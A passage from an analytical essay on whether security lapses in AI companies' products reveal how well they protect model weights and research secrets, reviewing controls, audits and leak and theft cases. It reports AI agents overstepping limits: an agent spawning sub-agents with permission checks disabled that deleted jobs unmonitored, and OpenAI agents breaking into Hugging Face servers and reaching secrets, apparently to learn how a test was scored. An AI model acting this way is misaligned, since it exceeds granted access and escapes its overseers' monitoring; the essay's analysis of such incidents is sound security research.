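Products and research may also share supporting systems. Many companies use single sign-on, which lets an employee log in once to reach everything they have permission to use. If the same sign-on service covers both the website and the training cluster, someone who takes control of it can impersonate employees on both. A shared build system, which turns source code into running software, could spread a malicious change to both. An administrator of a shared cloud account might be able to change the rules that keep its parts separate.

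Anthropic's 2025 report lists single sign-on and a secure build pipeline among the company's defences, but does not explain whether products and research have separate ones. Knowing this would help a great deal in judging the Claude Code leak. A mistake in using release tools reveals little about the research systems if the Claude Code team has its own tools, but is more worrying if the same tools also release the software that runs on the clusters.

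Existing controls can also have gaps. In 2025 Anthropic still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. ai.rud.is recounts a case from the August 2026 report in which an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover the agents, so the company found out from the deleted jobs. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

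This was a failure of basic security inside the research infrastructure, although no outside attacker was involved, and the public knows about it only because Anthropic chose to publish it. OpenAI has also reported that some of its own AI agents reached its research computers in July 2026. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during one of Anthropic's evaluations. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Test environments differ from weight stores, but both depend on someone setting the network rules correctly.

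Reporters have found many lapses in products and few in research systems, but this is weak evidence that the research systems are separate and better protected. Outsiders can scan a website but not a training cluster, so they would find more lapses in products even if developers were equally careless with both.

The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview is only weak evidence that Anthropic keeps its weights apart from its product systems. According to Anthropic's later account, as summarised by ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key. This seems to be the episode that Bloomberg reported in April 2026. The key gave them about two weeks' access to Mythos and other models. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and said that nobody had reached the weights. However, there is no sign that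 the contractors tried to do more than use the models.

The most thorough separation would be an air gap, where a network has no connection to the outside world. Anthropic records its progress towards this in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. In May 2026 the company was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes and run work in them to measure the loss of productivity, but it had not put much effort into physical security to match. It planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future".

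Anthropic is trying to make many small improvements by July 2027, on the principle that security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". This principle could support worries about small lapses, but only when the system with the lapse is part of a chain that leads to the weights.

### Methods are harder to wall off

Much of the case for separation does not apply to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe them as spread across code, documents, messages and researchers' minds. Researchers need to read and change code, so copies end up on laptops and in shared documents. The RAND team considered complete isolation extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. It listed 44 ways to steal insights. Most also apply to weights, but six are specific to insights, including reading a screen over someone's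 shoulder and getting a researcher to reveal information in friendly conversation.

Several of the 44 closely resemble application-layer lapses. The experts RAND consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit exposed keys and badly configured systems. At the second security level for insights, RAND's benchmark requires developers to keep API keys out of code that runs on customers' machines, restrict what a product's interfaces reveal, and share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. A developer that keeps publishing keys in such code therefore fails to meet a specific requirement of the benchmark.

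RAND's definition of insights includes "scaffolding and harnesses", the software around a model that helps it carry out tasks. Claude Code is a harness, so its leak was a loss of insights, though perhaps a modest one, since customers already had the code in compressed form.

So leaked code and files are better evidence of how well a developer protects its insights than of how well it protects its weights. Product engineers often know valuable methods and keep them in the same kinds of repositories and documents that leak. An egress limit would not stop someone from leaking a small file by mistake. A company that has twice published a product's source code by accident could plausibly publish some research code the same way.

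Even so, the evidence is only moderately good. A sensible company should restrict access to the recipe for its next model more tightly than access to code it already ships to customers. The draft announcement of Mythos was written for the public, and its writer needed to know what the model could do but not how Anthropic had trained it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also found that experts worried most about people, such as employees who talk too freely, and the number of keys a company has left on GitHub is a poor guide to how discreet its researchers are.

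### Who has checked the controls?

The argument from separation holds only if the controls work, and most of the public information about them comes from the companies. Anthropic's account is the fullest, but it has gaps. As ai.rud.is points out, the August 2026 report redacts caveats to six of the ten controls without identifying the six. Anthropic has a fair reason for this, since a list of weaknesses would help attackers, but readers can't tell whether the caveats are trivial or serious.

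Anthropic holds several general security certifications, some of which required outside audits. It also reported that outside auditors examined its initial plans for ASL-3 and suggested important improvements. Those suggestions concerned the design of the controls, which could still fail in operation. The company promised further outside reviews of how well its measures work. It did not include the auditors' findings in its report, so the public has only Anthropic's account of what they concluded.

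Other leading developers have published less. AI Lab Watch, a project that follows AI companies' safety practices, reviewed earlier versions of their policies. It found OpenAI's "High" security standard so vague that it would be hard to tell whether the company met it. The standard did not specify which attackers it should stop, and the reviewer guessed that it amounted to RAND's second security level or slightly better. AI Lab Watch also found that Google DeepMind's framework gave no details that would make its plans credible.

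xAI and Meta each made a short statement in 2025. xAI claimed that its security was sufficient to prevent a motivated attacker without government backing from stealing critical information about its models. Meta promised that, for its most dangerous models, it would restrict access to a small number of experts and guard against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Neither statement gives an outsider much to test.

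#### The dispute over Anthropic's standard

In late 2025, Oliver Habryka made the most detailed public challenge to any developer's claims. Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, is the critic who had pointed to Google's and Amazon's access to Claude. He argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy's promise of strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams.

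He argued that the many ordinary data centres from which Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude must hold copies of its weights. A senior executive at one of these companies could order staff to take the weights, arrange physical access and have the logs altered. A competent team with unlimited physical access to a machine could probably read the weights from its memory. The policy made no exception for cloud companies, so Anthropic had in effect promised to prevent such a theft, which it could not do.

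Habryka thought such a theft unlikely and gave about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He mainly objected that the policy promised more than the company could deliver.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners. Another staff member said instead that the policy did not cover this threat at all. On 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic had amended the policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders". The policy defined them as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights, and the staff member took this to include some people at partner companies.

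Habryka replied that nobody he had discussed the policy with outside Anthropic read "insider" that way. He thought that reading would raise the number of exempt people from perhaps 50 or 100 to as many as 3,000. The staff member doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to weights. It turned out that the staff member had meant this kind of access all along and did not know why the policy referred to access to systems instead. The staff member had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against cloud workers with physical access but no authorisation, but did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls.

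Another commenter cited the only independent evidence in the exchange, a review of the design of Amazon's Nitro servers by the security firm NCC Group. Amazon designs these servers so that no employee, however senior, can read customers' data, and NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka was not convinced that the hardware would withstand a skilled team with unrestricted access to the machines. He noted that Anthropic had published a paper on what such protection would require, and that most of those requirements were not yet standard practice. The review is useful evidence about Amazon's servers, but it doesn't cover the other two hosts or Anthropic's own systems.

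Anthropic's exclusion of insiders could also affect its protection against ordinary hackers. AI Lab Watch argued that many attackers can take over an insider's account, so a company that is vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. It suspected that Anthropic added the exclusion because the company could not meet the original standard in time. Two-person approval partly addresses this risk, because an attacker with one stolen account still needs a second person. Hardware keys and approved devices should also make the first account harder to steal. How much these measures help depends on how many people have standing access to weights without needing approval, and that number is not public.

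The exchange showed that Anthropic's standard was ambiguous and that its own staff gave different accounts of it, but not that anyone could steal the weights. Habryka's premise was that weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. If he is right, the security of Claude's weights depends partly on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. That complicates the original inference, because a careless release by the Claude Code team doesn't show how well those companies guard their data centres.

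#### Ratings and outside evaluators

Published ratings of AI companies do not fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The criteria include "containment measures", the security controls that prevent the theft or escape of a model. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because the criteria come from established practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

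These scores rate written commitments, which the researchers acknowledge may differ from what companies do. A developer could guard its weights well but score badly because it had written little down, or the reverse. The ratings are more informative about accountability. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, so most had not promised in these documents to have their own auditors check the work.

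The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, publishes an AI Safety Index that covers more of what companies do. According to Stelling and colleagues, it has 33 indicators in six domains. None of these domains is weight security, although the index does grade companies' safety frameworks, which may contain security plans. A company's grade is therefore very weak evidence of whether its weights are safe.

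METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the risks of automated research before the company updated the report. The review did not cover the appendix on weight security. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not.

Since then, both Anthropic and OpenAI have begun embedding outside assessors. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Anthropic says its embedded evaluators have unusually deep access to models and internal information, but its roadmap does not mention weight security as part of their work. The organisations involved mostly study how AI models behave, which requires different skills from breaking into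 a storage system.

In February and March 2026, according to ai.rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. A similar attack on the controls around the weights, with published results, would be much stronger evidence of how well Anthropic protects them than either its list of ten controls or its misplaced blog drafts.

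## Have weights or research secrets been lost through such lapses?

Weights that a developer meant to control have been leaked or stolen in at least three known cases. In two, someone passed on a copy that the developer had shared, and in the third, an intruder broke into a small company's code repositories. No public evidence connects a lapse to the loss of a leading developer's private model, but lapses have exposed research storage and led to a break-in that spread to far more valuable systems.

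### What it takes to get from a product to the weights

A leaked credential is the most direct route to the weights. For it to expose them, someone has to find it before the developer cancels it, it has to work from the finder's own computer, and it has to allow reading the weight files, not just sending requests to a running model. xAI's leaked keys met every condition except the last. The Hugging Face token that Wiz found, which gave access to about 1,000 private models, apparently met all three.

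Where products and research share a login system, someone who steals an account gets the same access as its owner. That could be a great deal if the owner is an engineer who works on both the chatbot and the training cluster, though it might be very little if the owner works in marketing. The danger therefore depends on how freely the company grants permissions and whether it revokes them when people change jobs.

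To steal weights through a shared build pipeline, an intruder would have to alter the code, or one of the outside packages it relies on, without a reviewer noticing. The altered software would then have to run on a machine that can read the weights. Because reading the code is not enough, the Claude Code leak did not make such an attack possible by itself.

A machine that serves a model to customers must hold the model's weights, so an intruder who can run commands on that machine needs few further steps to obtain them.

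Whichever route the thief takes, they have to get the files out of the network before anyone stops them. This is a serious obstacle if the model is several terabytes, but hardly one if it is a few gigabytes. Most lapses probably fail at least one of these conditions, but readers usually can't tell which, because news reports seldom cover what else a key gives access to or which networks a server could contact.

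### Weights that escaped

The closest case to a theft of weights through an ordinary security failure happened at NovelAI, a subscription service that generates stories and pictures. On 6 October 2022, three days after the company launched its image generator, intruders broke into its GitHub account and other code repositories. Copies of its software and models were soon circulating online.

A complaint from NovelAI's developer, Anlatan, confirms that its models were among the leaked files. In a takedown notice that GitHub (2022) published at the end of November, nearly two months after the break-in, Anlatan objected to a user whose project linked to downloads of its leaked software. It wrote that this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing "our model and development code", and it listed more than 20 copies of the project that other people had made.

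Anlatan did not explain in the notice how the intruder got into the repositories. The intruder could have used a leaked key, a reused password or a more skilful attack. Nor did Anlatan admit to leaving the repositories unprotected. It answered "No" to a question on the form about whether it had technological measures to control access to its work, but that question concerns copy protection of the kind that copyright law forbids people to bypass. In the same notice, Anlatan wrote that the user had no authorisation to access the original repository.

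The NovelAI case is a poor guide to the largest developers. NovelAI had built its image generator on Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public, so it lost only its own improvements. An image model like this takes up a few gigabytes, small enough to keep beside the code and download over a home connection. A company could not handle models that take up terabytes so casually.

Meta lost control of LLaMA, its first widely used family of language models, without any break-in. It announced the models in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a public download link on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Presumably an approved researcher, or someone they had shared the files with, passed them on. Better protection of Meta's own servers would not have prevented this, because Meta had given out the leaked copy on conditions it could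 not enforce.

In late January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online under the name "Miqu", also by way of 4chan. VentureBeat reported that some users suspected Mistral had released it covertly. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" in a post that TechBriefly (2024) reproduced. He described the model as an old one that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". Mistral had made it quickly, by further training Meta's Llama 2, so that the company could start working with a few selected customers.

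Mensch had an interest in making the loss sound small, and the model was better than "old" suggests. The Decoder reported that it matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, in most early user tests, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning its numbers were stored less precisely to make the file smaller. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a copy to the customer who received it, but not recover the weights.

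Nobody can recall model weights once they have been posted online. Bengio and colleagues note that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but that anyone determined can still find a copy that somebody has saved or posted elsewhere.

The LLaMA and Miqu leaks support the worry that a developer's control over its weights is only as good as the discretion of everyone it gives a copy to. A perfectly secured website would not have changed that, so neither leak supports the idea that application-layer lapses lead to lost weights.

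### Stolen methods and a sabotaged training run

People have stolen research secrets from two of the leading developers. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that an outside hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. How the hacker got in is not public, so the theft could have begun with a lapse or with something harder to prevent.

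According to the newspaper's sources, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. This is only modest evidence that weights are easier to isolate than methods, because the sources did not say whether the hacker tried to reach those systems and failed or just took what was on the forum.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, committed the best-documented theft of AI secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During this time, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and then founded and ran another Chinese company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the files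 to a personal computer.

The files described the hardware and software behind Google's models, including the design of its Tensor Processing Units (its own AI chips), its systems built on graphics chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The department's account does not list model weights among the stolen material. A thief with these documents would still have needed to build the computers and train a model on them, although Ding told potential investors that copying and modifying Google's technology would make this possible.

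Ding had legitimate access to the material, and no lapse in a Google product played any part. Google had taken the obvious precautions. The US Department of Justice indictment describes confidentiality terms in Ding's contract, security training for all staff and often extra training for those on sensitive projects. According to the indictment, Ding evaded Google's monitoring by copying text from source files into the notes application on a company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them. Google found these uploads only in January 2024, when it searched Ding's network history after learning that he had presented himself to investors as the head of a Chinese company.

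In a later ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If a disorganized thief could copy documents for nearly a year from a company with Google's resources, a careful one might well have done better. But documents are small, and the same method would not have worked on a file of several terabytes.

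In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts, but the theft convictions stood. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that the conduct would benefit China's government.

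On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered restitution of about $189,000. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) put the fine at $25,000, while Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) put it at $2,500. Ding has appealed, and the US State Department has sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

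In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for allegedly sabotaging model training in a research project. It denied rumours that the interference had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said that its commercial models were unharmed. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million).

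ByteDance did not accuse the intern of stealing weights. The case is still relevant because anyone who can disrupt a training run has access to the research infrastructure, and the intern got that access through an ordinary position in the company. Scanning the company's websites would not have given any warning, and the public heard about the case only when rumours forced ByteDance to respond.

### Two lapses at Microsoft

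Two incidents at Microsoft are much better evidence for the argument from lapses. One began with the kind of mistake that outsiders find in public code. In September 2023, Wiz reported that Microsoft's AI researchers had published a GitHub project with a link for downloading image-recognition models. The link contained a token that granted access to the Microsoft cloud storage it pointed to.

The token covered the whole storage account, which held 38 terabytes of data, although whoever created it could have limited it to the files that the team wanted to share. The data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The token also allowed its holder to change and delete files, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in the models for others to download. The first version of the link dated from July 2020, and Microsoft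 cancelled the token in June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it.

Microsoft said the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. The models the team had meant to share were public anyway, and neither company reported a theft of private weights. But a single careless link in public code had left a research team's storage open for almost three years. If the same account had held an unreleased model, anyone who followed the link could have copied it. Like the link, the Hugging Face token that Wiz later discovered gave far more access than its purpose required.

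The other incident shows how an intruder can move from a neglected system to an important one. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a hacking group it calls Midnight Blizzard had been reading its executives' email. The American and British governments consider the group part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft's account of the intrusion is unusually detailed.

In late November 2023 the group tried common passwords on a limited number of accounts, limiting its attempts to avoid notice, until one worked. The account belonged to an old test environment and needed only a password to log in. It was of little use by itself, but the group used it to take over an old test application that had extensive permissions in Microsoft's corporate systems. The group used those permissions to create more applications and give them access to employees' mailboxes. It then read messages belonging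 to senior leaders and to security and legal staff.

Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January, about seven weeks after it began. In March, it said the group had used secrets found in the stolen emails to get into some of Microsoft's source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft did not report losing any model weights.

This is a plain case of lateral movement, and every stage depended on something basic that Microsoft had neglected. Microsoft's staff had forgotten about a permission, so they might have said, wrongly, that the test account was not connected to anything important. Defenders of a company with a leaky database often say the same about the database. A company's first assurance that a lapse was isolated therefore deserves some scepticism until the company has checked what the exposed system could reach.

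However, outsiders had not reported the weakness that led to the email intrusion, which was in a test environment rather than a product. A list of Microsoft's publicised lapses in 2023 would therefore have omitted it. By September, the list would have included the storage link, but that had nothing to do with the intrusion. At most, the link might have led a reader to suspect, correctly, that Microsoft was generally careless with permissions.

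### What eight cases can show

The table groups the cases by what happened, starting with the three in which weights escaped.

| Case | Way in | What the developer lost or exposed | Did a lapse cause or precede it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Break-in at its code repositories | Source code and model files | Unknown |
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Copies that Meta had given to approved researchers | Weights | No |
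| Mistral's "Miqu", January 2024 | A copy that Mistral had given to a customer | Weights of an older model | No |
| OpenAI's internal forum, early 2023 | Unknown | Details of its technology | Unknown |
| Google (Ding), 2022–2023 | An employee's own access | More than 2,000 pages on chips and supercomputers | No |
| ByteDance, 2024 | An intern's own access | Work on a research project, through alleged sabotage | No |
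| Microsoft's storage link, 2020–2023 | A token in public code | 38 terabytes exposed; no reported theft | Yes |
| Microsoft's email, 2023–2024 | An old test account | Emails, then some source code | Yes, but in a test system and not a product |

In four of the eight cases, the person responsible already had permission to use what they took, passed on or disrupted. Lapses clearly enabled two others, both at Microsoft. The cause of the remaining two, at NovelAI and OpenAI, is unknown. If lapses caused both, they would account for as many cases as people with permission did.

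For weights alone the count is even smaller. Three sets of weights escaped, and at most one of them, NovelAI's, did so through a lapse. Suppose that NovelAI's did not. It would be tempting to conclude that lapses hardly ever cost anyone their weights, but three cases can't support that. If lapses caused half of all losses of weights, and the cases were independent, the chance of seeing three losses in a row without one would be

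0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125,

or one in eight. A result that common doesn't rule out much.

These cases are also not a random sample. All three losses of weights became known because someone posted the files publicly. People who leak models to forums are mostly hobbyists and acquaintances of insiders, and their methods may be quite different from those of a thief who wants to keep the model private. The two Microsoft cases are well documented because Wiz publishes what it finds and Microsoft chose to explain an embarrassing attack. The table would not include a developer that kept a similar incident quiet.

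The cases also leave out the many lapses that led to nothing. In its 2025 survey, Wiz found working credentials from roughly 30 prominent AI companies. It did not report that anybody had used one to steal weights, but it was looking for credentials, not for signs that intruders had used them. The cases therefore show that a lapse can give access to research storage or start a wider intrusion, but they provide almost no evidence of how often that happens.

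### The record of confirmed thefts

Bengio and colleagues wrote that as of December 2025 there were "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft". They added that leading AI companies had suffered other breaches, such as the intrusion into Microsoft's email.

LLaMA and Miqu don't contradict Bengio and colleagues' statement, because the same passage distinguishes theft from leakage, and in both cases the weights were leaked by people the developer had sent them to, or by those people's contacts. NovelAI is harder to reconcile with the statement, because an outsider broke into the company's repositories and the company later complained that people were distributing its model. Most people would call that a theft of weights. Perhaps Bengio and colleagues meant only the most capable models, which are the subject of the passage, or did not regard the origin of NovelAI's files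 as confirmed. Their statement is most defensible if it means that nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading developer's closed model.

Several incidents in 2026 sounded like losses of weights or research secrets but appear to have involved only model outputs. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an incident database entry from March, has an AI-generated summary that describes distillation. Anthropic had accused Chinese firms of using large networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities, not of copying files. The outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview in April also got only answers, as far as anyone has reported.

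The July break-in at Hugging Face was potentially more serious because so many companies keep private models there. OpenAI's AI agents carried it out during a test of their hacking skills. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and also broke into OpenAI's systems, reaching hundreds of stored secrets. METR, which investigated in August, thought the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, which makes a deliberate theft of weights less likely. But the agents already had some of the access needed for such a theft, since they could run code on those servers and read stored secrets, and a human thief with the same access would have had other aims.

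None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights. That is reassuring only to the extent that such a theft would be likely to become known, and the chance of that might be quite low if a state were responsible.

Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a theft may go unnoticed. A state would gain most by keeping the theft secret, unlike someone who posts a model on a forum and wants people to notice, because a developer that learned of the theft would close the route and the state would lose its chance at the next model. The state could run the stolen copy on its own computers, where no outsider would see the answers. If it used the copy to improve a model that it later released, any resemblance might look like the result of distillation.

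A developer might not discover a theft by itself. Google discovered Ding's uploads only after a tip about his business, some 20 months after they began. In a more worrying case in 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used one of the company's signing keys to forge logins and read American officials' email. The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The following year, the US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. Weights are harder to steal unnoticed than a key, but *AI Security Priorities* counts protecting them from the most capable adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

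A developer that discovered a theft might not disclose it. OpenAI told its employees and board about the forum intrusion in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI, according to *The New York Times*, which revealed the intrusion more than a year later. Executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The law does not necessarily require disclosure either. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, as passed, requires developers to report a theft of weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

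Governments may sometimes know more about thefts than the companies do. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers lack access to governments' classified intelligence on threats. An intelligence agency that learned of a theft by spying on the thief might warn the developer privately, or might protect its source by telling nobody. Even when a case reaches court, a state's part in it can be hard to prove. The FBI called Ding's conviction the first for AI-related economic espionage, but that part of the verdict was set aside less than seven months later.

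Some invented numbers show how little the silence proves. Suppose that, before considering the public record, someone gives a 20% chance that a state has already stolen a leading model, and thinks that one such theft in four would have become public by now. Having heard of none, they should revise the 20% to

(0.20 × 0.75) ÷ (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 0.16.

Their estimate has fallen by about four percentage points because no theft has been confirmed. If they thought three-quarters of thefts would have become public, it would have fallen to about 6%.

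## Do lapses in products reflect security across the whole company?

A lapse that gives nobody a route to the weights could still be a symptom of something that endangers them. On this view, an open database matters mainly for what it reveals about the company that left it open. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The same leaders, budgets, deadlines and review habits shape every system a company runs.
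2. A basic security failure reveals what those leaders tolerate and how good those habits are.
3. So a basic failure in a product is evidence about systems that nobody outside the company can see.

This modest version of the argument is hard to reject, because a company that never checks anything will presumably neglect its research clusters as well as its website. People can still disagree about how strong the evidence is, which depends mostly on the first premise. A company's leaders and habits may affect the security of every system a little without making all of them equally secure.

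### Who makes the argument

After a second xAI API key leaked, Philippe Caturegli, the consultant who publicised the first leak, said "One leak is a mistake," but that repeated leaks of the same type of key were a sign of deeper negligence, according to TechRadar's *DOGE employee leaks private xAI API key from sensitive database* (2025). He also argued that a developer who can't keep an API key private may be no more careful with sensitive government information "behind closed doors". His argument infers hidden practices from a visible lapse, but it concerns a government worker's handling of government data rather than an AI company's protection of its model weights.

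Journalists have mostly hinted that lapses in products reflect security across the whole company. Axios said the Claude Code leak added to doubts about Anthropic's security, and contrasted it with the company's reputation for putting safety first. *Anthropic accidentally exposes system behind Claude Code* (Ghaffary and Anderson), published by Bloomberg, made the same contrast. The contrast makes the story more interesting, but it isn't evidence of how well Anthropic protects its weights, because it would be just as strong if that protection were perfect.

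Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic US representative, went further in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) reports that he asked about the leak and why the company had relaxed some of its internal safety protocols, as if both might come from the same change in priorities. He warned that the United States would lose its advantage if someone replicated Claude. But the leaked code was for the tool around the model, and nobody could have rebuilt Claude from it.

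Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, judged the whole industry much more harshly in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, writing that security at AI labs "isn't much better than 'random startup security'". He based this on how the labs protected their research, not on lapses in products. He complained that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, that the labs did almost no background checks, that they kept sensitive material on easily hacked web services, and that researchers gossiped at parties. If he was right, this was much better evidence than a leaked key, because it concerned the research itself. But it is one person's account, and it predates Anthropic's ASL-3 controls.

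Aschenbrenner's essays also give a possible reason for the first premise. A security measure that slows research by 10% may not be worthwhile for a company racing its competitors, even if it would benefit the whole country. That incentive would affect the security of both the website and the training cluster.

### What investigators found inside Microsoft

The best documented support for the culture argument comes from outside the AI industry. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of US officials and private experts, spent seven months investigating the theft of American officials' email. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

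The intrusion depended on a signing key. When someone logs in to an email service, the service issues a token, a digital pass that it signs with a secret key. Other systems check the signature before letting the user in. Anyone with the key can make passes for other people's accounts, which is why the Board compared such keys to crown jewels. A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that the Board linked to China, had a key that Microsoft created in 2016. The group used it to read mail at 22 organisations and in more than 500 personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

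The Board identified a series of avoidable errors. Microsoft used to replace the signing keys for its consumer accounts by hand. In 2021 a replacement caused a major outage, so the company stopped replacing them. It did not build an automatic system to do so, or an alarm for keys that were too old. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but the key still worked two years later.

A consumer key should not have opened government mailboxes in any case. Microsoft had set up a shared service listing the valid keys for both consumer and business accounts, because customers wanted one. But Microsoft had not properly updated the software meant to tell the two kinds of key apart.

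Storm-0558 had also been inside Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. It had broken into the laptop of an engineer at a company Microsoft later bought, and Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials without noticing the breach. Whether the group got the key that way is unknown. In September 2023 Microsoft published a likely explanation of the theft. It realised soon afterwards that it had no evidence for an essential part of that explanation, but did not correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

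The Board based its judgement about Microsoft's culture on all the failings together, and wrote that "any one of the failings described above might be understandable" individually. It also asked Microsoft's competitors what they did, which makes its list of errors more persuasive, since investigators could probably compile a long list for any large company after a disaster. In response to an attack in 2009, Google had rebuilt its login system to record most of the tokens it issued and replace keys automatically where it could. Amazon and Oracle had their own ways of limiting what a stolen key could do. Microsoft had faced the same threat but had not made comparable changes.

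Some of the failings were also decisions, such as the decisions to stop replacing keys and to leave a false explanation online. Decisions reveal more about a company's priorities than slips do. The Board also cited the separate intrusion through an old test account that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024. Another of its seven reasons, the importance of Microsoft's products, is a reason to hold the company to a high standard, not evidence about its culture.

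The Board could reach this judgement because Microsoft gave it briefings and written answers, and because it spoke to 20 organisations and individual experts in all. Someone who reads that Anthropic published the wrong file learns about one error, but not which managers had heard about the risk, what else those managers were spending money on, or whether OpenAI and Google have a check that would have caught it.

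The Board also reasoned in a different direction from the critics of AI developers. It started with the loss of something extremely valuable, examined how Microsoft had protected it, and traced the failure to the company's culture. It did not test whether an outsider could have inferred how well Microsoft protected its signing keys from the company's public lapses. The Board studied Microsoft because of the intrusion, and companies with equally bad habits but better luck do not get a review. The case therefore shows that a poor culture can weaken the security of a company's most valuable systems, but not how often it does.

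### Why the weights might be an exception

After the Claude Code leak, a contributor to an online discussion, *The Claude Code Source Leak*, objected that the dangerous part of Claude is its weights, which had not leaked. A sensible company spends its security budget where a loss would hurt most, so it may guard its weights closely even if it gives little attention to its blog system.

A developer could plausibly protect its model weights better than its products, but this has to be shown for each company. Microsoft had strong reasons to guard its signing keys, yet the Cyber Safety Review Board found that it had not protected them sufficiently. Anthropic's published list of controls is some evidence that it protects its weights better, but outsiders have checked little of the list.

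There is also evidence of basic mistakes on the research side. The *Oversight letter to Anthropic regarding security incidents*, from the office of US Rep. Casar, describes a test environment that Anthropic had arranged with an outside partner, Irregular. A misunderstanding between the two left the environment connected to the internet when it should not have been.

Another objection is that different people run the two kinds of system. The engineers who package a coding tool for npm may never touch a training cluster. Some of the best evidence for this view is in the Board's report, which condemned Microsoft's culture but also showed that its security varied a good deal from one system to the next. Microsoft's consumer login system was more than 20 years old and relied on people to replace its keys, while its newer business system replaced them automatically. The same executives were responsible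 for both. After the intrusion, Microsoft issued its new keys from the business system's infrastructure, which it considered safer.

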